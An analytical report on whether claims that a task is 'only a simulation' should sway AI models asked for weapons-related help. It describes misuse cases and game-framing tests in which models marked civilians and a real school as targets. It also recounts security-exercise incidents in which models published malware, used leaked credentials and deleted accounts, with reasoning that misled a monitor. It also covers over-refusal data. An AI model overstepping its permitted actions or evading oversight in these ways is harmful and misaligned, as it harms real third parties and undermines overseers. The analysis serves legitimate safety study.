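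How much a model adds depends on who uses it. A national military already has its own planners and software, and Anthropic expects AI to strengthen states mainly where they are short of analysts or engineers. The Chinese researcher may therefore have benefited mainly from getting through 12 versions quickly, rather than from learning anything the armed forces didn't know.

### Simulation as a normal stage of weapons engineering

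The simulations in Yemen and Russia were part of building the weapons. Legitimate defence companies also use simulation in development. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Applied Intuition UK flew a swarm of eight drones in a British test in April 2026. Hennings Haahr, describing the work, called simulation "a key accelerator". Engineers can run thousands of trials faster than real time and remove basic faults without returning to a live test range each time. Humans would make any decision to use lethal force in Applied Intuition's system, unlike in the Russian team's design, but the two projects used simulation for much the same purpose.

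Anthropic maps the Yemeni cell's work onto the "V", a diagram that engineers use to plan complicated projects. The left arm runs down from the overall requirements to the design of each part, and the right arm runs up through assembly and testing. Engineers use simulation on both arms, first to choose a design before they build anything and later to find out why a test went wrong. Someone who is running simulations may therefore be near the start of a weapons project or may have just run a field test.

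### The groups' existing hardware and expertise

*AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), Akash Shah's analysis for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the Yemeni cell used Claude to make up for a shortage of trained engineers, a common problem for armed groups. Shah writes that there is no earlier public example of an armed group relying so heavily on a commercial coding tool in place of engineers. He sees a possible pattern because the Russian freelancers used the same method in an unrelated conflict. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) also reports that the cell's software would otherwise have needed a team of engineers.

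The weapons-development cases support a narrower claim than Shah's title suggests. They are good evidence that a model can take over software work in an existing weapons programme, but poor evidence that it can turn a beginner into a missile engineer. According to Anthropic, the people involved were writing software for hardware they already had access to and knew how to work with, and the Russian team was specialised. These groups seem to have been short of programming labour, whereas Matt Smith, the reporter who tried to build an attack drone, lacked almost everything else. Shah describes the aim as better precision and range for ballistic missiles, but the only test on record was of a much smaller rocket, and it apparently failed.

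There is also some doubt about who the cell worked for. Shah's title names the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, but Anthropic gives only the cell's location. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it had a large organisation behind it. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* uses a database of more than 370 items captured in almost 140 seizures of shipments bound for the movement, and describes a weapons programme that is still developing.

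AI models are probably becoming more useful for weapons software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving the software on a drone or missile. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, calls the cases a sign of what is to come. That seems likely because the models have improved quickly at simulated weapons tasks. But six cases can't establish a trend, and a company that gets better at finding such users will report more of them even if their number stays the same.

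### Tools that outlast a ban

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the three projects and has since added classifiers for weapons requests. The bans stop further help from Claude, but the users keep what they already have. Anthropic has evidence that the Yemeni cell had built an offline simulation toolkit that runs without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The cell can keep testing designs with it. Unless it has found another model, it has lost AI help with programming and advice on failed tests.

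Alongside Claude, the Chinese researcher ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the planning suite. This gave the researcher a different kind of protection, because Anthropic can't switch that model off.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant worked with the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models at the operator's site, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

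A simulator can stay useful for an especially long time, because its owner can use it to test one design after another. A change to the rocket may make a piece of guidance code useless but require only a few new numbers in the simulator. Help with a simulation can therefore matter more in the long run than one would expect of work that isn't on the weapon itself.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything public about these three projects comes from Anthropic's reading of its own customers' conversations. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) rightly presents the cases as Anthropic's allegations. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally exposed weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware, which other experts can re-examine. Outsiders can't re-examine private chat logs, nor can they test the links to a Russian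 university or a Chinese military academy, which Anthropic inferred from evidence it has only partly published.

Anthropic's view was also incomplete, because it could read what people asked Claude but could not watch the rocket fly or see what they did with other tools. The company says the cases it published are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so we can't use them to estimate how common weapons projects are among its users. They also leave out any group that escaped detection.

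Anthropic had reasons to want attention for its report. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that the report came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A list of exposed weapons projects makes a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. But Anthropic also admits that its safeguards let through some of the Yemeni cell's requests, and it had little reason to invent that. The basic account of what people asked for is probably sound, but the claims about their identities and affiliations deserve more caution.

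In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies have to decide what counts as safe, and so make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. In the weapons cases, Anthropic set the rules, investigated the users and imposed the bans itself.

### What the users told Claude

In its case summaries, Anthropic does not report that anyone in these three projects called the work a game or a simulation. It says in general terms that the people in the weapons-development cases hid their purpose and divided the work among many sessions. Two of the other cases involved a more specific story. Someone developing an anti-torpedo system, probably for a Chinese manufacturer, claimed to be an equipment maker in the American defence sector. A buyer with Russian defence customers said that a shipment of magnetic sensors was for civilian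 biomedical work.

The cases therefore don't establish how often a simulation claim is false, but they do show that a weapons project could truthfully ask for help with a simulator. The Yemeni cell was simulating flights, and the Russian team had a simulated drone swarm.

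## What the claim "it is only a simulation" tells a model

Somebody building a weapon can make a true simulation claim, as the Yemeni cell could have. People with no bad intentions have also falsely told models that everything around them was simulated. Both claims are weak evidence, but for different reasons, because they are about different things.

### Claims about use and claims about the scene

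A user who asks for tracking software and says it will run only in a simulator is making a claim about what they, and anyone who later gets a copy, will do with it. The model can't observe any of that. Even an honest claim can stop being true, for instance if a student who wanted the software for a course later buys a drone and runs it there.

A user who shows a model an aerial picture and says it comes from a game is making a claim about the scene. So is a company that has a model operate a web browser and says the shop on the screen is a mock-up. Such a claim is already true or false when the model reads it, and the model may have its own evidence, such as how the picture looks or how the shop's server responds.

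If a claim about use is false, somebody still has to get the software working on a machine before it can hurt anyone. But a false claim about the scene can lead the model to do the damage itself, for example by placing an order in the "mock" shop that charges a real card.

"It's only a game" can mean that the scene is artificial or that the result will stay inside the simulator, and either can be true without the other. A flight simulator may use real satellite photographs as scenery, so a model that labels buildings for it is labeling a real town. A network trained only on simulated racing gates has guided a real drone. A model that treats one claim as proof of the other can therefore make a serious mistake.

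### What a story needs

Writers also ask models about weapons that don't exist, but a weapon in a story only has to seem to work. Suppose a thriller writer wants a drone to follow a courier through a crowded market. A few sentences about the whine of the motors and the operator's bored face will convince most readers, even if the drone could never fly. A model can help with the whole scene without providing anything that would work in a real weapon.

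A simulator needs code that runs, and a good one exposes mistakes that no reader of a story would notice. The model therefore can't answer a request for a simulator by staying vague about the dangerous parts, as it can with a story. Games fall somewhere in between, because the player has to see convincing behaviour but the code can take shortcuts, such as reading the target's position from memory.

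This makes a fictional purpose easier to check against the request. If the thriller writer asks for tracking code that runs on a particular companion computer, the novel no longer explains the request. The same request is ordinary from someone who uses a simulator, because software-in-the-loop testing uses exactly that kind of code. A simulator is therefore the better excuse for someone with something to hide, since it explains why everything has to work.

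### The claim as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

P(H | C) / P(N | C) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(C | H) / P(C | N)]

H means that the user intends harm, N that the user doesn't, and C that the user makes the simulation claim. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the user intends harm after making the claim. The right side is the odds before the claim, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often users who intend harm make the claim divided by how often other users do.

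Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model for a camera tracker and 10 of them want it for a weapon. The odds of harm are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Suppose also that 60 per cent of each group say the tracker is for a simulator. The claim then comes from 6 people who want a weapon and 594 who don't, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 99.

It is easy to miss this, because 594 of the 600 people who made the claim were harmless, which sounds like a good reason to trust it. But the people who didn't make the claim were just as likely to be harmless. The claim is informative only if the two groups make it at different rates:

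| Harmful users who make the claim | Harmless users who make it | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harm with the claim | Odds of harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 1 to 198 | 1 to 57 |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 66 | 1 to 396 |

In the last row, a user who makes the claim is slightly more likely to be harmful. This is plausible, because many harmless people never think to explain themselves, while someone with a weapon in mind has a reason to. We can't tell from the published weapons cases which row is closest to the truth. The rates would also change if models began to rely on the claim, because harmful users would learn to make it and it would soon become less reliable.

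The calculation is about the user's intentions, not whether their claim is true. A weapons developer who has a simulator counts as a harmful user telling the truth. So if weapons developers use simulators about as often as students do, proof that the simulator exists would do little to lower the odds of harm.

### Details that are hard to fake

Some users back up the claim with details. By the same rule, a detail is useful if harmful users would supply it less often than harmless ones, usually because supplying it would put the harmful users at a disadvantage.

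A user needs only one sentence to claim a job title, a university course or a deadline. Professional cover stories can be specific and still false, as the anti-torpedo developer's was. A long history of innocent requests takes more effort to fake, but it doesn't prove good intent either, since most of the Russian drone team's accounts contained only ordinary work.

Several details that are easy to fake are weaker evidence than one that is hard to fake. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the details are independent, and someone who makes up a student can also make up a university, supervisor and exam date with no extra effort.

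The project itself is better evidence than the claim that it is a simulation. Suppose a user shares the code of a game in which the engine supplies every enemy's position, and asks for one more function that works the same way. Somebody could fake the project, but the function they received could not detect a real target or steer a real aircraft, so it would lack most of what they wanted.

A model can also learn something by offering code that reads exact positions from the simulator instead of using camera input. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of harmless users would accept this code but only 10 per cent of harmful users would. If the odds of harm start at 1 to 99, they fall to 1 to 792 for a user who accepts and rise to 1 to 22 for a user who insists on camera input. Even so, 22 of every 23 users who insist would be harmless, and many of them would be robotics students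 whose assignment is to use the camera.

Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a contract with a company whose identity the model's developer has checked, is harder to fake than anything a user can type. But it mostly establishes who the user is, and the person who built the attack planner for Taiwan seems to have had genuine links to research institutions.

### Target selection with and without a game claim

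Those examples concern claims about use. In November 2026, two researchers at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how models respond to claims about the scene. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three settings. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

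For the first setting, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with almost 200 camera views. The scene contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also villagers, journalists, medics and ambulances. The models had to mark targets in pictures from attack drones, bombers and observer drones.

The second was a long survey in which a model looked at a series of drone pictures and reported whether it could see people in each one. A simulated strike followed every positive report, and the model then saw a picture of the result. In one version the model also chose where the drone went next.

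The third setting used real satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab, Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

Some models readily picked targets in the drone pictures without being told it was a game. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time. Others mostly held back until the researchers told them they were playing a game. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half the models identified targets straight away, and almost all did so once told it was a game.

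The first two rows of the table give the figures Wilkins reports for the drone pictures, and the rest give EconoTimes' figures for Minab.

| Model | What the percentage measures | No game claim | Game claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the school | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the school | 0% | 28% |
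| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the school | 0% | 34% |

Each Minab percentage comes from 32 trials. Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times without the game claim and 23 times with it, so the claim made no measurable difference. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) has 69 per cent in its headline, which is the rate without the claim. The OpenAI models never marked the school without the claim but did so 9, 13 and 11 times with it, which is very unlikely to be chance. The claim seems to have removed a reluctance in these models that was also preventing mistakes.

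In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Most of the models that stopped resumed when the researchers presented the task as a game.

These results measure the models' willingness to select targets. A model would count as having selected "at least one target" whether it marked a tank or an ambulance, so the rise from 6 to 92 per cent doesn't measure attacks on civilians, although Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The researchers did not assess how accurately the models found targets, whether their choices complied with the laws of war, or how well the models would work in a deployed weapon. They also didn't ask for decisions to strike, which models usually refuse to make. No classifier blocked any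 request, so the results reflect only the models' own training.

EconoTimes reports that Vals AI considers general-purpose models too slow and too large to be practical for live targeting, just as they are for piloting drones. The researchers worry more about people using the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage, which could then train a small, fast targeting system. Labeling hardly depends on speed. A user could also claim that real footage came from a game, and the labels would be just as useful for training.

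### Whether the models judged the pictures correctly

One could argue that the models made no mistake in marking targets, because they may have understood their situation. Most of the drone scenes were computer graphics, the researchers told the models it was a game, and nobody was in danger.

This is a fair objection to treating the drone figures as proof that the models believed something false. But if the graphics had made it clear that the scene was artificial, GPT-6 Astra would have had little reason to hold back in 94 per cent of cases before anyone mentioned a game. Either the pictures left it unsure, or it recognised them as artificial and refused anyway. In both cases the sentence about the game changed its behaviour, and anyone can add that sentence to a real photograph.

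The satellite tests are closer to the problem because the school was real. The game claim raised the OpenAI models' rates in these tests too. A game can use real photographs, so the image doesn't prove the claim was false, but a model shown a picture of an actual town had less reason to think its answer couldn't matter.

Astra's 92 per cent on the drone pictures covers any target, while its 28 per cent at Minab covers one particular building, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether it is harder to fool with real images. A better test would give models matching real and artificial pictures of the same kind of scene. If a model were weighing the evidence, the game claim would affect its answers to the real pictures much less than its answers to the artificial ones.

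Another reason to doubt the claim, even when the picture is obviously artificial, is that a game rarely needs a vision model to find the people in its pictures, because it already has their positions. Some harmless projects do need one, such as a computer player that sees only what a human player would see. But "it's a game" explains a request for enemy behaviour much better than a request to find people in an aerial photograph.

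### Models that attacked real systems during simulated tests

In the Vals AI tests, the people making the game claim knew how much of it was true, but in several incidents that Anthropic made public in 2026, nobody involved knew how much of the claim was true. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a much longer analysis of why the models behaved as they did.

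Each model was doing a standard security exercise called capture the flag, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document from the exercise that told employees to install software that didn't exist. It decided to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and at first thought this required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service and published the package. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but 15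 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into a live database.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and hardly considered the question again.

The test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and ran a long series of checks to find out whether what it saw was real. It decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, attacked neighbouring computers and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

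Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were instead wrong about what they had permission to attack. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real company's website, but mistook it for part of the exercise because the name almost matched that of its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but treated strangers' computers as part of the exercise.

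### How the models misread the evidence

In July, Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. That view had some merit. Good security exercises include realistic details, so a realistic website doesn't prove that the internet is real.

Anthropic's September analysis reflects worse on the models. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement at only 1 per cent of its actions. For the research model's period of checking, the equivalent figures were 66 per cent for outputs shown in isolation and 31 per cent for the model's actions at the time. The models could interpret the evidence, but they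 interpreted it differently once they had a task to finish and a plan under way.

Odds help explain how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts out treating a simulation as 100 times as likely as the real internet, and that each output it sees would be twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, simulation is still much more likely. But ten independent outputs multiply the odds of reality by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes reality about ten times as likely as simulation. A model that explains each output away and then forgets it will never reach that conclusion. The outputs in a real case aren't fully independent, because one very good replica could account for many of them, so the true shift would be smaller. Mythos 5 also seems to have treated some evidence of the real internet as evidence of a simulation. When security scanners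 installed its package, it took them for actors in the exercise.

The model's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic replayed it, stopping at different points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, the share had fallen to almost zero.

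Anthropic then changed details in the replays to see what would have stopped each model.

| Model | Change to the replay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | It said far more often that the target might be real, but continued about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It always abandoned its original way of uploading, but in 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
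| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems it could attack | 90% stopped if the reminder came last, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Permission to end the task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% still accessed the company's site, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% still accessed it, nearly all of them only to read |
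| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | None accessed it |

Replays are imperfect evidence because the model starts in the middle of an attack and may continue partly to stay consistent with its earlier actions. Still, it is fairly clear that direct statements about reality or permission had a large effect and that hints about reality had little.

Training may have contributed, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in another one. During training, Mythos 5 once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, but a model that learns to reason this way will do damage the first time it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

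Mythos 5's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation also, in effect, convinced its monitor, a second AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact. When Anthropic gave this system the records of the incident, it flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly mentioned a simulation, the figure rose to about 50 per cent.

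Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar doubt about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed the test.

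### When a model cannot tell

Mythos 5 wrote several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It would have done better to check whether the step would be acceptable in both cases. Reading a file that the exercise provides is acceptable either way, but publishing malicious software on what might be a public registry is acceptable only if the registry is fake. This check doesn't require the model to work out what is real, which these models did badly.

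A model that always doubted the claim "it is only a simulation" would be far too timid. A model playing a shooting game has to shoot, and a security tester needs a model that will attack a practice computer. In most games there is little reason to doubt the claim, because only the game engine can carry out the model's commands. Doubt arises when a command travels over a connection that also reaches real systems, or when the answer is information about a real place.

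The people who set the task can remove much of that doubt. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had listed the systems they could attack. A list from a stranger is still only a claim, but it is more useful than "this is a simulation" because the model can compare it with what it finds. A computer that isn't on the list is off limits, even if it is simulated.

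A model also needs a way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. It went looking elsewhere only after the first failure. A model that can't tell whether a system is real should be able to report the problem and leave the task unfinished, without losing anything by it.

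It should also stop early, before it has worked on a plan for hours. Since fresh copies of Mythos 5 interpret the evidence so differently, a model in doubt could ask a copy that hasn't been working on the task. That would help only if fresh copies also recognise simulated systems as simulated, because otherwise they would warn that every exercise was real.

Testers might object that a model this careful would refuse to attack convincing fake targets, so they would learn less about what it can do. That is a real drawback for tests of ability, although a clear list of permitted systems should reduce it. But the same care makes behaviour easier to test. A tester needs a perfect imitation of the world if a model behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real, but an imperfect one will do if the model behaves the same way in both cases.

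## Whether the claim or the output's function should decide

A model that asks whether a step would be acceptable both inside and outside a simulation doesn't have to know which of the two it is in. It can treat a request for code the same way, by asking what the code could do if somebody ran it on a real machine. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. What an output can do does not depend on what the user calls it.
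2. Some outputs work on hardware with little further work.
3. A model usually cannot verify a simulation claim.
4. For outputs that work on hardware, the claim therefore lowers the expected harm only a little.
5. A model should therefore judge requests for such outputs by what the output can do.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the last two. A model can also judge a request by its function and still help, since most control code can do nothing worse than cause a minor drone crash.

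The closest published version of the argument comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies base refusals on the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose.

### One task under two descriptions

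A model may refuse to write a program when it is described one way and agree to write the same program when it is described another way. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests to search cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

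In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with 36 biology questions when they changed only the general instruction before each question. Refusal rates shifted by between 27 and 87 percentage points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, and by at most 7 for two Claude models. But consistency isn't enough, because a model that refuses almost everything is also consistent. In the main test, Claude models were much more likely to refuse than the others.

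The description in a request can change the output itself. A model told that a script is for an arcade game may write one that takes positions from the game engine, when it might otherwise have written one that uses a camera. The two scripts differ in function, so the model can still judge the one it is about to write by what it does. Planning software like the suite with targets in Taiwan is harder to judge, because what it can do depends partly on data that the user loads later.

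A model should still consider a user's stated purpose. Harmless users almost never say they want to hurt someone, so a model should take such a statement seriously, even though "it's only a simulation" is weak evidence of harmless intent. Anthropic adds that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated users, because more sophisticated ones know how to hide their purpose.

### The reality gap and missing hardware

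The second step is easier to doubt, since racing policies that did well in a simulator have crashed in real flight. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) expects AI weapons to have hidden faults like those of self-driving cars, and argues that developers need real-world tests to find them. If so, code that has run only in a simulator is still far from being a weapon, especially if the user has no drone.

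But Cummings is writing about weapons that have to be precise and predictable. An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders might accept a cheap drone that fails four times out of five, and its hidden faults would make it more dangerous to everyone nearby. Whether the hardware is missing also depends on the user rather than the code, and the groups in Yemen and Russia already had theirs.

The objection still excludes a lot of code, such as policies tuned to one simulated drone and detectors trained only on rendered streets. So the second step is true of some outputs, but a model can't assume it is true of every program that chases something.

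### What a company can check

A model can't verify much from inside a conversation, but the company that runs it can ask for documents, and a coding assistant can read the project it is working on. These checks are the best reason to doubt the third step.

They have limits. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Intended use is even harder to verify, because there is no equivalent of a passport to show what someone will later do with a tracker. But Anthropic had been able to offer one of the models, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted organisations, so slower checks on a few customers are practical.

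Even a perfect check of someone's identity and honesty could miss the real purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Those researchers could have told a model so in good faith. An account may also serve more than one person, as with one Anthropic investigated that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

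Project context is more useful when it limits what the code can do, as when the code is for a game whose engine supplies every position. The context is then evidence of the output's function rather than the user's purpose.

The third step therefore holds when the claim is just a sentence typed by an anonymous user. If a company has checked a customer's identity, employer and project, the model has much more evidence than the claim alone, and the fourth step no longer follows.

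### Calculating expected harm

The fourth step also needs a measure of harm. A simple one, for a single request, is

expected harm = p × u × H

where p is the share of harmful users among the people who make such a request, u is the uplift, written as the increase in a harmful user's chance of causing harm, and H is the size of that harm. On the other side is the benefit to everyone else, (1 − p) × b, where b is what a harmless user gains from the answer. Helping does more good than harm if

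p / (1 − p) < b / (u × H)

The left side is the odds that the user is harmful, and the right side is the break-even point. A simulation claim can change only the left side, through p. Transferability, meaning how readily the code works on real hardware, affects the right side, because code that works only in the simulator gives a harmful user almost no uplift.

Others weigh similar factors. Anthropic's guidance on Claude's behavior lists the probability of harm, its severity, the number of people affected, and how much difference Claude's help makes. Linder and colleagues rate five properties of a request. Two, how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much expertise it would take, correspond to uplift. The others are the damage a completed attack could do, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

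The two requests from the start of the report show how the formula works, using invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 people make each request and 10 of those people intend harm. The benefit to one harmless user is 1 unit, and the harm of one successful attack is 100,000 units. Answering the arcade missile request raises a harmful user's chance of success by one in a million, and answering the camera tracker request raises it by one in 200.

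| | Arcade missile | Camera tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift (u) | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm of helping all 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Benefit to the 990 harmless users | 990 | 990 |
| Break-even odds that a user is harmful | 10 to 1 | 1 to 500 |

With the missile, helping is right unless more than ten in every eleven users are harmful, so a user's stated purpose hardly matters. With the tracker, the starting odds of 1 to 99 are about five times too high for helping to be right. In the most favourable case from the earlier Bayes calculation, 30 per cent of harmful users and 60 per cent of harmless ones make the simulation claim. Out of 1,000 users, 3 harmful and 594 harmless ones would then make it, and helping them would still do 1,500 units of expected harm for a benefit of 594.

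At those rates, helping people who make the claim is worthwhile if the uplift is below about 0.2 per cent, and helping the others is worthwhile only if it is below about 0.06 per cent. The claim therefore changes the answer only in the fairly narrow range between those values, where a model should help the first group and refuse the second. But harmful users would then have a good reason to start making the claim. If the uplift is 0.1 per cent and 60 per cent of harmful users make the claim, helping everyone who makes it does 600 units of harm for 594 units of benefit, so taking the claim into account no longer has an advantage.

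So the fourth step is usually right, but it doesn't follow from the third alone. Even an unverifiable claim would justify helping with the tracker if harmless users made it at least five times as often as harmful ones. Anthropic's guidance for Claude is similar. Claude should generally give people the benefit of the doubt, but it can decline a task that would be harmful enough if the person's claims were false, even when this particular person is honest.

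### Rare attackers and free code

The formula also shows that the weakest part of the argument is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. If almost nobody who asks for a tracker is harmful, the expected harm is small whether or not the claim is informative. With one harmful user in 10,000, helping 1,000 people with the tracker would do 50 units of expected harm for a benefit of about 1,000, so a model would be wrong to refuse.

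Nobody has published the true share. It is surely tiny among all users, but p covers only the people who ask for a particular output, and they can be very different from users as a whole. Film crews and students ask for programs that follow any moving object, but far fewer of them ask for one that has to tell soldiers in two uniforms apart. Linder and colleagues treat the rarity of legitimate requests as a weak sign of bad intent, and warn that much legitimate work is also rare.

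A low share is also less reassuring when the possible harm is very large. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The formula can justify such a margin for attacks that would affect millions of people, but less easily for a small drone that can hurt a few.

A second objection is that refusing achieves nothing if the code is already freely available, because the model then gives a harmful user no extra help. Fable 5's suspension shows why it matters to compare a model's output with what users can get elsewhere. The suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the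 same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it made the right comparison.

However, harmless users can download free code too, so they lose less when the model refuses. Suppose that a free tracker cuts the model's uplift from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. The expected harm of helping all 1,000 people falls from 5,000 to 500, which is less than the benefit of 990, so the model should help. But if the free tracker also cuts the benefit by nine tenths, to 99, the model should refuse. Free code is a reason to help only if it replaces a larger share of the model's help to harmful users than of its help to harmless ones. That may be true when the harmful user is an engineer with months to spare and the harmless one is a student with a close deadline, but it may not be when the harmful user is a beginner who could never have adapted the code alone.

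Open-weight models raise the same question. Kimi K3's lag behind the best models varied widely across Anthropic's drone tasks, so a refusal from one of them would deny a harmful user little on some tasks and a lot on others. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually.

Two of Anthropic's biology cases show what can happen after a refusal. In one, Anthropic found a platform for researchers that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In the other, a researcher working on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained limited uplift, mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. A refusal can therefore reduce uplift even when other models are available, if those models are less capable.

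Companies should also be careful with the argument that someone else will supply the code. If every company relied on it, they would all supply the code, and the argument would be true because they had relied on it.

### What refusals cost

The benefit to harmless users is easy to underestimate because nobody reports a student's unfinished assignment. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Recent measurements suggest models refuse a lot of legitimate work in some fields.

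In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design. The questions came in sets of three that described the same task but named different proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a germ under the strictest controls. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

The models that refused most often weren't always the best at telling risky requests from harmless ones. The team measured this with Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. But the score measures how well a model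 separates subjects, which isn't the same as separating harmful users from harmless ones. For example, someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote.

A single refusal can also prevent a whole task from being finished. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design tools, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. A student whose coding assistant writes nine parts of a simulator and refuses the tenth may be left with nothing that runs.

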